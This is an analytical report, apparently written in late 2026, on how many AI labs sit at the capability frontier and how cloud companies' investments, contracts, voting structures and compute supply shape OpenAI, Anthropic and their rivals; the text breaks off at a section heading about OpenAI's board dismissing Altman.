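A developer counts as being at the frontier if its best public model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had released a certain number of months earlier. The table shows the results for four lags, at the end of 2023 and on August 2, 2026.

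| Must match the best model from | End of 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months earlier | 1: OpenAI | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 6 months earlier | 1: OpenAI | 4: the same two, Moonshot AI, Alibaba |
| 9 months earlier | 1: OpenAI | 9: the same four, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| 12 months earlier | About 7: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, 01.AI, Google, Stability AI, Meta | 11: the same nine, Thinking Machines, MiniMax |

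The 12-month figure for 2023 is rough because the scores start in February 2023. It uses a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 instead of the one OpenAI had at the end of 2022.

OpenAI is the only lab in most of the 2023 column because GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, no model since then has led for much more than three months. The number of labs at the frontier has therefore grown under every version of the rule, but the 2026 count could be anywhere from two to eleven.

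Google is missing from the first two rows in August 2026 because its best model scored 154.6, just below the six-month mark of 155.1. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and high enough to meet even the three-month rule.

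Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index to measure lags for December 2026. Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public model, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If we combine the two indexes, at least five developers meet the six-month rule for the frontier in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and, by a few days, Amazon.

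Fewer labs qualify as frontier labs on harder tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, which suggests that only OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier.

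Ordinary users notice much less difference. On the website Arena, people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) describes a November ranking in which Google came first, Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, only 39 points behind the leader. On a standard Elo scale, that gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

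A list of companies that build large models would be far longer. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began their search with 36 "major model providers". Their list was a starting point for mapping the industry, so it includes many companies far from the frontier, but it leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu.

Counting frontier labs by training compute works badly, because a threshold of 10^26 operations would include xAI but could easily miss the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. California and New York both use this threshold in their laws on frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower than GPT-5, which came out four weeks later. Anthropic also trained most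 of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations.

These rankings all compare public models, so they may understate the lead of labs that have not released their best models. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186 on the company's own version of Epoch's index, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2. The seven-point gap is roughly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

A lag of six to nine months seems the most useful cutoff for deciding which labs survived as competitors, because a lab that close can still catch up with one good model, as Google did in October.

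### How developers with different backers have fared

The next table compares each developer's closest approach to the frontier before 2026 with its best model up to August 2, 2026. Each model's lag is the time between the first release of a model at least as good, by any developer, and its own release. The lags are calculated from Epoch's scores and rounded to whole months.

| Developer | Main source of money | Closest approach before 2026 | Lag | Best model by August 2026 | Lag |
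|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft at first | GPT-4 and others | Led | GPT-5.5 Pro | Led |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google at first | Claude 3 Opus and others | Led | Claude Fable 5 | Led |
| Google | Its own business | Gemini 3 Pro and others | Led | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Meta | Its own business | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 1 month | Muse Spark 1.1 | 7 months |
| xAI | Elon Musk and other investors | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 months | Grok 4.5 | 7 months |
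| Mistral | Mostly financial investors | Large 2, July 2024 | 3 months | Medium 3.5 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek | The investment firm High-Flyer | R1, January 2025 | 1 month | V4 Flash | 8 months |
| Alibaba | Its own business | Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 3 months | Qwen 3.8 Max | 5 months |
| Moonshot | Investors including Alibaba and Tencent | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 7 months | Kimi K3 | 4 months |

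The two labs that rival cloud companies funded were ahead in mid-2026, and almost every other developer had fallen back. Some of that decline arises because the table compares later models with each developer's best earlier moment. We would expect a later model to look worse by that comparison even if nothing had changed.

Google and Meta show that a rich technology company can reach the frontier without an outside backer. Google has led the index several times, most recently with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It needs a strong model for search and other products, so it would presumably have built one even without a cloud business.

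Meta is a better test because it makes its money from advertising and had no large cloud business to defend. It released its first Llama model in February 2023, and by July 2024 it was only about a month behind the best public model. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about seven months behind. The Muse models, introduced in April 2026, have partly closed the gap. Meta fell behind even though it had plenty of money throughout, so money alone doesn't keep a developer at the front.

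xAI is the clearest case of a start-up that reached the frontier without a hyperscaler. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it is now part of SpaceX. It built its own supercomputers instead of relying on one of the three large clouds, and in July 2025 Grok 4 was within three months of the best public model. By 2026 SpaceX had enough computing to rent some of it to Anthropic. xAI therefore disproves the strongest version of the claim, that no independent lab could get enough computing without a cloud backer. But few founders can raise money as easily as Musk, so it says little about what Anthropic could have done in 2023.

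Mistral, a French start-up, came nearly as close to the frontier as xAI and then fell further behind. Its Large 2 model of July 2024 was about three months behind the frontier, but its Medium 3.5 model of April 2026 only reached the level that OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier. Microsoft bought a small stake in Mistral, but no cloud company supported it on the scale that Amazon supported Anthropic. Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses, has no model in Epoch's index. Both companies show that a lab can survive commercially without staying near the frontier.

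Thinking Machines is evidence that new labs can still enter the field. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, founded it in 2025 and started with venture capital. In July 2026 its first models in the index were about nine months behind the best. Its investors already knew how valuable a successful lab could become, so its funding is a poor guide to what an unproven lab could have raised in 2023.

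### Three start-ups that lost their leaders

The cloud companies also hired people away from independent developers. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of his colleagues from Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, which was building AI that could operate other software. Google hired the founders of Character.AI, including Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. The cloud companies did not buy the start-ups, but each start-up lost the people most able to build a new frontier model.

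Inflection complicates this comparison because it did not last as an independent competitor even though Microsoft had invested in it. A cloud company that wants a good model can fund a lab or hire its researchers, and rivalry gives it a reason to do either.

These three start-ups were not equal to the two labs that the cloud companies supported, so subtracting three from two does not show that rivalry reduced the number of developers. None of the three has a score in Epoch's index, and only Inflection and Adept appear on the list that Cen and colleagues used. Character.AI was mostly a consumer chatbot company by 2024, and Adept worked on a narrower product than a general chatbot.

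How much the deals reduced competition depends on what would have happened to the three start-ups without them. If their leaders left because they could no longer pay for training, the start-ups would soon have stopped competing anyway. If they could have raised more money, Microsoft, Amazon and Google removed possible future competitors. Cloud companies were also using many of the scarce chips that start-ups wanted at the time of the hires, so they may have helped create the difficulties that made their offers attractive.

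Some of the lost independent effort may have reappeared inside the cloud companies. Amazon's Nova Pro, released in December 2024, scored 124 on Epoch's index, below GPT-4's score from 21 months earlier. Two years later, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind by Raschka's measure. The people from Adept were not responsible for all of that progress, but Amazon has become a serious developer. This makes up for the loss of Adept in the number of frontier developers, but customers who want a supplier independent of the large clouds still have one fewer to choose from.

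### The Chinese comparison

China offers a second test because it has its own large cloud companies and its own independent labs. Four of the nine developers that met the nine-month rule in August 2026 were Chinese. Raschka estimates that China's best open-weight models lag about three months behind American ones. A Mozilla report puts the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mantell and Stewart report that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

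Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, resembles Anthropic in that its investors include cloud companies with models of their own, Alibaba and Tencent. In November 2025, Moonshot's best model was about seven months behind the frontier. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was four months behind and scored higher than any Google model at the time.

DeepSeek had no cloud backer. It came out of the research lab of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm, as Grogan notes. When its R1 model was released in January 2025, it was about a month behind the best public model on Epoch's index and 130 days behind on Raschka's. DeepSeek is the best evidence that a small, independent lab could get close to the frontier by using computing more efficiently.

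Grogan explains that the model behind R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at each step, so each step needs much less calculation. DeepSeek also trained it with less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. American labs knew these methods too, and Grogan blames circular financing for their failure to economise.

Later evidence has weakened that argument. GPT-5 and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than 10^26 operations to train, so labs with cloud backers also learned to economise on compute. DeepSeek's early result may also have made the argument look stronger than it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. They contrast it with Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3, which can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth.

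Moonshot has since overtaken DeepSeek. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 151, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released four days later, scored 149. By the end of July Moonshot led 157 to 154. This fits the idea that a lab can reach the frontier once without a cloud backer but needs one to stay there.

With only two labs, though, the difference could have many other causes, and it may not come from computing at all. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4 Pro, while Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, the model before K2.6, so V4 Pro probably had a larger training run than K2.6. Both companies also publish their models, so each can learn from the other's work, and neither one's progress shows what it could have achieved alone.

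Evidence from China gives only modest support to the claim that rivalry between cloud companies kept labs alive. Chinese cloud companies, like American ones, fund labs that compete with their own models, so the pattern is not limited to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But DeepSeek stayed within nine months of the frontier without a cloud backer, closer than Mistral did.

### Did the backers simply pick the winners?

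Cloud companies choose good labs to fund, so a lab with a backer may do well for the same reasons that it attracted the backer. If labs with backers do better than labs without them, that alone doesn't show that the backing helped.

Epoch's scores show this selection. When Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, Anthropic's best model scored 121. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126, and the best models from Stability AI, Google and Meta scored 117, 115 and 114. Amazon's choice of the second-ranked lab fits the rivalry explanation, since it could not back OpenAI, but it also means that Anthropic was ahead of most of the field before it received any money from Amazon.

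A fairer comparison would follow two labs that started with similar scores and then received very different amounts of money. Anthropic and Mistral come closest. When Mistral released its Large model on February 26, 2024, it scored 121.0, and Anthropic's best public model scored 121.1. Three days later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 and ended GPT-4's long lead. By August 2026 the gap between the two labs was 20 points, or about 17 months of progress.

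Mistral got nothing comparable to the billions that Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic over those years. The gap between the two labs grew, as we would expect if that money mattered. However, the labs were never as similar as their scores on that February day. Claude 3 Opus must already have been almost finished, Anthropic was two years older, and its founders had worked on OpenAI's largest models. Mistral also put more effort into small models that customers could run themselves.

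xAI provides a comparison in the other direction. It had no hyperscaler behind it but got huge amounts of computing, and it came close to the frontier within about two years. So the computing mattered more than who provided it. In 2023 a hyperscaler was the most likely provider for a lab without a billionaire founder.

### Would better algorithms have been enough?

If labs improve mainly by finding better methods, a lab short of computing could have kept up through good research. The strongest recent evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The paper is about how labs should limit the pace of AI development, but its figures also bear on how much computing a lab needs.

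According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run.

A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

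Many labs could afford a $140 million final training run, but that run is only a small part of what a frontier lab pays for. Kaplan also described computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs use it to test ideas, to generate artificial training data, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. To find the few ideas that make the final run cheap, a lab has to try many that fail. It also needs computing to serve its users, whose payments fund the next round of research.

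A lab without a rich backer could still use public improvements in data and training methods for free. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public training methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. The leading labs also have unpublished data and methods.

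*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper training does not necessarily let small labs catch up. The paper distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect lets a developer get better results from the same budget. Large investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually reach each new level first. They can also widen their lead by spending more or keeping their discoveries secret.

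No other developer matched GPT-4's performance in 2023. By the end of 2024, eight had: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Mistral took only five months longer than Anthropic, with a small fraction of the money. Staying close to the best models afterwards was much harder, and Mistral failed.

Anthropic could probably have matched GPT-4 without Amazon's and Google's money, perhaps some months later. That money seems to have mattered more for the next generations of models. Better algorithms reduced the cost of each advance in capability, but the leading labs spent the savings on further advances.

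### Which labs owe their place to cloud rivalry?

The case that cloud rivalry mattered is strongest for Anthropic. It had no parent company or billionaire founder to fund it and relied instead on two competing cloud companies. The most similar lab without such support fell far behind. Without that money, Anthropic might well have survived as a company, in roughly Mistral's current position, but it probably would not have been leading the index in 2026.

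OpenAI needed Microsoft at least as much, but is a weaker example of cloud rivalry's effects. It had one cloud backer at a time, and Microsoft's 2019 emails are more about Google's AI research than about cloud customers. Moonshot is a possible third case, although its rise is recent and DeepSeek stayed fairly close without a cloud backer. Google, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had other sources of money and would probably have built strong models in any case.

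From the August 2026 scores, we estimate that there would be one fewer frontier developer under every version of the rule if Anthropic had never released a competitive model and every other developer had made the same progress. The count would fall from two to one with a three-month lag, from four to three with a six-month lag, and from nine to eight with a nine-month lag. The claim that there would otherwise be only one or two frontier labs is therefore right with a three-month lag and clearly wrong with the longer lags. Even with a three-month lag, Google would have brought the count back to two by October.

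Removing OpenAI as well would raise the number of frontier developers, with a six-month lag, from four to six, because the best remaining models are much closer to one another. The six would be Moonshot, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. But the best score would fall from 162 to 157, a loss of about four months of progress.

This calculation assumes that the other developers would have done the same work without the two leaders, which is doubtful. They would have had more chips and researchers, but less competition and fewer published ideas to copy. Microsoft and Amazon would also have had more reason to build frontier models themselves. Still, the calculation suggests that the cloud companies' money did more to improve the best models than to increase the number of companies near the frontier.

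## Contracts: what rights the cloud companies hold over the labs

Even if cloud money kept Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, it added two competitors only to the extent that the labs make their own decisions. A lab that needed Amazon's permission to sell to Amazon's customers would be closer to a supplier than a rival.

A cloud company can influence a lab in four ways:

- Votes: it uses its shares to elect directors or block decisions.
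- Conditions on money: it promises to invest but pays only if the lab meets certain terms.
- Control of supply: it provides computing that the lab cannot easily get elsewhere.
- Access to information: it learns the lab's prices, plans or methods while competing with it.

Non-voting shares take away the votes and leave the other three in place.

### How OpenAI regained the freedom to buy and sell

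In July 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to develop new supercomputing technology on Azure (Microsoft, 2019). The deal let OpenAI train larger models than it could have paid for itself. OpenAI had previously taken its Dota system to Google, but it could no longer take projects to another cloud.

Microsoft announced that, under the exclusivity terms of its January 2023 agreement with OpenAI, Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software use a model. A software company could buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft, but its requests ran on Azure either way. OpenAI gained billions of dollars for larger models and stressed that its non-profit still governed it.

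OpenAI gained some choice of supplier in January 2025, when Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could now seek offers from other cloud companies, but Microsoft could match an offer and take the contract. This discourages other cloud companies from bidding, because they might spend months planning data centres for OpenAI and then lose the work to Microsoft. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI building its own capacity, mainly for research and training, so OpenAI had evidently needed permission. In the same agreement, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

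Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Without the right of first refusal in place, any cloud provider could win OpenAI's computing contracts outright. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies, run everything except its API on any cloud, and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

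The API would stay on Azure, except for US national security customers, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to confirm it. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. When it later announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the October terms had not changed.

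The API exclusivity ended in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so the change let it sell everything there. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030. Those payments now have a total cap, but reaching AGI no longer ends them.

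| Agreement | Where OpenAI could get new computing | Where it could sell its API |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure | No API yet; Microsoft was its preferred partner for selling technology |
| January 2023 | Azure | Azure |
| January 2025 | Its own data centres, or another cloud if Microsoft did not match the offer | Azure |
| October 2025 | Any cloud | Azure, except to US national security customers |
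| April 2026 | Any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |

Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing freely six months before it let OpenAI sell its API freely. It probably lost little by giving up its hold on OpenAI's computing contracts, because chips were scarce and OpenAI had just ordered another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The API exclusivity was worth more because businesses that wanted the API had to use a service that ran on Azure. Bloomberg Law says the exclusivity boosted Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom.

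A cloud monopolist would have had no use for that clause. Microsoft kept it in October 2025, when it opened OpenAI's computing contracts to other clouds. This is good evidence that competition between clouds shaped the partnership by then, even if fear of Google's research mattered more in 2019.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft still has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Under the October 2025 agreement, it could use OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The definition excludes a model's architecture, its weights (the parameters learned in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning it, so Microsoft's rights to these last longer.

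The licence gives Microsoft much of what it would get from owning a frontier lab. If OpenAI moved all its computing to Amazon, Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's models from its own data centres. OpenAI therefore gains little in negotiations by threatening to leave. Since April 2026 the licence has been non-exclusive, so OpenAI can offer similar rights to other companies, but it cannot revoke Microsoft's.

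The October agreement also freed Microsoft to "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". If this freedom was new, the earlier contract must have restricted Microsoft's own work on frontier models. Nadella testified that Microsoft backed OpenAI instead of an internal lab because computing was scarce, but the contract seems to have been another obstacle to an internal lab. The partnership may therefore have supported OpenAI partly by holding back Microsoft's own frontier development.

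As of October, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would still be subject to computing limits. Those limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train the leading models. Microsoft could now work with OpenAI's competitors, and it invested in Anthropic the following month.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but cannot elect any directors. Their non-voting Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value as the Class A shares sold to the public. Lichtenberg compares these stakes with Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which helped rescue a competitor.

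Anthropic divides control of the company among several other groups. Anthropic describes the arrangement in its November filing:

| Class of share | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| Class F | A company set up by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
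| Class A | Public and other shareholders | One vote a share |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust is meant to help Anthropic balance profit with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. The trust would take over only once enough of them had left. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities. Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

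Even with votes, the cloud companies would not have much power. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so all other shareholders split the remaining 49.9%. If every Class N share had one vote, Amazon and Google's 28% of the shares would give them about 14% of the total vote. They still could not outvote the founders, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

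Google's purchase at the listing suggests that it placed little value on voting rights. Anthropic (2026) announced that public investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Google paid the same price for shares with no vote. It may have preferred them, since a stake without votes is easier to defend to a competition regulator.

Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon cannot gain votes by keeping its shares, but it could sell a large block to a buyer who could vote them. Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, such a sale would mainly add outside pressure.

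### Conditions on the money

Nolan (2026) reported that Google promised Anthropic $40 billion in April 2026, with all but the first $10 billion depending on milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie all of the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. According to Zinner, the targets apply to Anthropic's sales over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer a payment if Anthropic misses them. The money also depends on conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies.

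Anthropic can draw Amazon's remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity in their commercial agreements. Each step presumably requires Amazon to build capacity as well as Anthropic to order it, so Amazon may have some control over when it has to pay.

Outsiders cannot tell how demanding any of these conditions are. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets, the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money, the price of chips and several conversion prices. Securities rules allow this for information that a company keeps confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Anthropic says, however, that it has exceeded Google's revenue targets in the past.

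The conditions give Google and Amazon little power over Anthropic in late 2026. After the listing, the two companies were holding back roughly $25 billion, of which only about $10 billion was Google's. Even before the listing, Anthropic had almost six times that total in cash, investments and unused credit. In 2023, when Anthropic had hardly any sales, a similar condition on Amazon's money could have determined whether the lab trained its next model.

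Anthropic is also most likely to miss a revenue target when it most needs Google's money. If customers left for another lab, Anthropic's sales would fall while its computing bills stayed the same, and Google could then defer its investment.

Amazon can convert its notes into Anthropic shares only up to 12% of the company, and Google has a similar limit of 14.99%. These limits don't protect Anthropic, because each investor can waive its own. Amazon chose not to waive its limit for the listing, so the limit seems to serve Amazon's interests, perhaps by keeping its stake below some legal or accounting threshold.

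Amazon's 14.6% stake is probably within the 12% limit, because the two percentages probably use different share counts. The 14.6% counts only stock that Anthropic has issued. At $83 a share, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, which must include options and other claims not yet converted into stock. Amazon holds about 10.7% of that larger total.

The notes also protect Amazon if Anthropic fails. Anthropic still owes $6.2 billion on them without interest, and the shares Amazon could get instead were worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon would want repayment only if those shares had lost nearly all their value. It could then recover the loan by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, so Anthropic might lose that income just when it was short of cash.

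### Control of supply

The cloud companies get more influence from supplying data centre capacity than from votes or conditions on funding, because Anthropic cannot replace a large data centre quickly. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum it has promised Amazon or Google, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end the contract only if the cloud company seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

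Microsoft's contract is similar, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. That right could matter in practice, because according to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies, besides putting their own needs first, may favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft now each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If either runs short of chips, it has to choose between its own AI teams and two labs it partly owns. A supplier can slow a lab down without using any shareholder votes, by delivering late or offering its best chips to someone else first.

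The long contracts also protect the lab, since a cloud company that has promised capacity cannot simply give it to a higher bidder. The level of protection depends on delivery dates and penalties, and Anthropic has not published the full commercial terms.

### Access to information

Amazon, Google and Microsoft see what customers pay for Claude through their marketplaces. Anthropic warns that this gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", and that they may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Google could use this knowledge when it offers Gemini to the same businesses, as could Amazon when it offers Nova.

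A competitor that knows Claude's prices can undercut them by just enough to win a customer. It can also see which uses of Claude are growing and improve its own model for those. A cloud company learns what sells in its marketplace by running it, so none of this requires disloyal staff. Internal rules could stop the marketplace team from sharing this information with the model team, but outsiders would struggle to check whether staff followed them.

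Microsoft has much greater access to OpenAI. Its licence to OpenAI's weights and confidential methods could help it build a competing model. Anthropic's warning is about cloud companies knowing a competitor's prices, which helps them sell against it. But the FTC staff found that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, so a cloud company can also gain some of a lab's technology through the lab's products.

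Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The warning shows that Anthropic does not consider non-voting shares a complete solution to these conflicts. It does not prove that a cloud company has misused its position, because companies have to list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

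### The UK test of material influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had to decide whether ties like these amount to control. The CMA can review a deal as a merger if one company gains at least material influence over another, meaning it can affect the other's commercial policy. To judge this, the CMA considers votes, board seats, financial arrangements and dependence on a supplier. A company has a higher level of control, called de facto control, if it can in practice determine the other's policy without owning most of it. Moving from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger.

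In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control, which would have counted as a new merger. The CMA normally has only four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, so it was years too late to review the original investment.

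The CMA found that Microsoft had been able to influence a frontier lab's policy for almost six years. This finding supports critics who say that a cloud company can have power over a lab without a majority stake. The CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it warned against reading its decision as clearing the partnership.

The CMA's decision also applies only to the partnership as it stood at the time. Microsoft has since given up its right of first refusal and the API exclusivity, both of which had made OpenAI more dependent on it. If Microsoft later gained de facto control, the CMA could treat that as a new merger.

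### One backer or several

A lab's bargaining power depends on its alternatives if talks fail. Until 2025, OpenAI's contract left it with no other source of large amounts of computing. Anthropic dealt with two cloud companies from 2023, so it could tell each that the other would take its business.

The 2023 agreements suggest that a lab could get freer terms when two clouds were bidding for it. In January, OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusivity over its research, products and API, even though it had just released the most successful product in the industry. In September, Anthropic was a weaker lab with far fewer users, but it promised only to make Amazon its "primary" cloud and kept its relationship with Google.

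The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI was renewing a contract that already tied it to Azure, so it could not have invited other bids. Microsoft was also offering more than twice as much money as Amazon, and might have insisted on more in return from any lab. Still, the weaker lab got the freer contract, which is hard to explain by its own bargaining strength.

Having several clouds also means that a delay at Microsoft does less harm to Anthropic if Amazon's machines arrive on time. If one cloud raised its marketplace fee sharply, Anthropic could encourage customers to buy Claude through another. But each new marketplace lets one more competitor see part of Anthropic's business.

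The cloud companies have also reduced their dependence on individual labs. This lets them use competition between labs to negotiate better terms, as labs can do with competing clouds. Microsoft, for example, sells both OpenAI's models and Claude, and it owns shares in both developers. If Anthropic threatened to leave Azure, Microsoft could direct some of its customers to OpenAI's models.

Custom chips make a lab's threat to leave its cloud provider less convincing. To make software run fast, engineers tune it to the chip's design, such as how the chip moves data between memory and processor. Software tuned for Amazon's Trainium will not run well on Google's TPU without a lot of rewriting and testing. Trainium ties a lab especially strongly to Amazon because Amazon designs the chip and rents it out through its own cloud.

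Anthropic has already done much of this work by using Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips at the same time. Its engineers have to maintain software for all of them, but it can move work between them more easily than a lab that uses only one. Nvidia's chips tie a lab least to any one cloud, because many companies rent them out. TPUs have become less restrictive too, since several providers, including Google, will supply the TPU capacity Anthropic has agreed to buy for 2028 to 2031, though Google still controls the design.

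A commitment to spend a minimum amount with one cloud restricts a lab's choices even when its software would run on any cloud. Suppose a lab uses $10 billion of computing a year from one cloud and has promised to spend at least $8 billion there. A second cloud then offers the same computing for 20% less.

| What the lab does | Yearly bill with no minimum | Yearly bill with an $8bn minimum |
|---|---|---|
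| Stays with the first cloud | $10bn | $10bn |
| Moves everything | $8bn | $16bn |
| Moves one-fifth of its work | $9.6bn | $9.6bn |

The minimum commitment reduces the most the lab could save by switching from $2 billion to $0.4 billion, because the lab can move only what it has not promised to the first cloud. If rewriting its software cost $0.5 billion, the lab would not recover that cost within a year. The first cloud therefore has little reason to match the lower price.

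A lab regains some bargaining power as it grows. If it needs $20 billion of computing the next year, it can buy up to $12 billion of that from the second cloud company and save $2.4 billion, which easily covers the cost of new software. Frontier labs have grown quickly enough for each contract to be bigger than the last, so the cloud companies have a reason to treat them well. If growth stopped, a lab could be left with years of payments to its existing suppliers and no new business to offer their competitors.

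Shorter contracts would avoid this problem but make a lab's access to computing less secure. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI division let either side leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then stop paying if demand fell, but SpaceX, which is also a competitor, could take the computing away. At full capacity, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the yearly average of its minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

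## Disputes: what happened when a lab and its cloud backer disagreed

When a cloud company and a lab disagree openly, outsiders can see who gives in. This is hard to tell from the cloud company's rights alone, because it may never use them or may get its way without them. Microsoft and OpenAI have had four well-documented disputes. A fifth conflict, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, tested whether cloud companies would abandon a lab they fund, and whose models they resell, when the government turned against it.

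### The OpenAI board dismisses Altman

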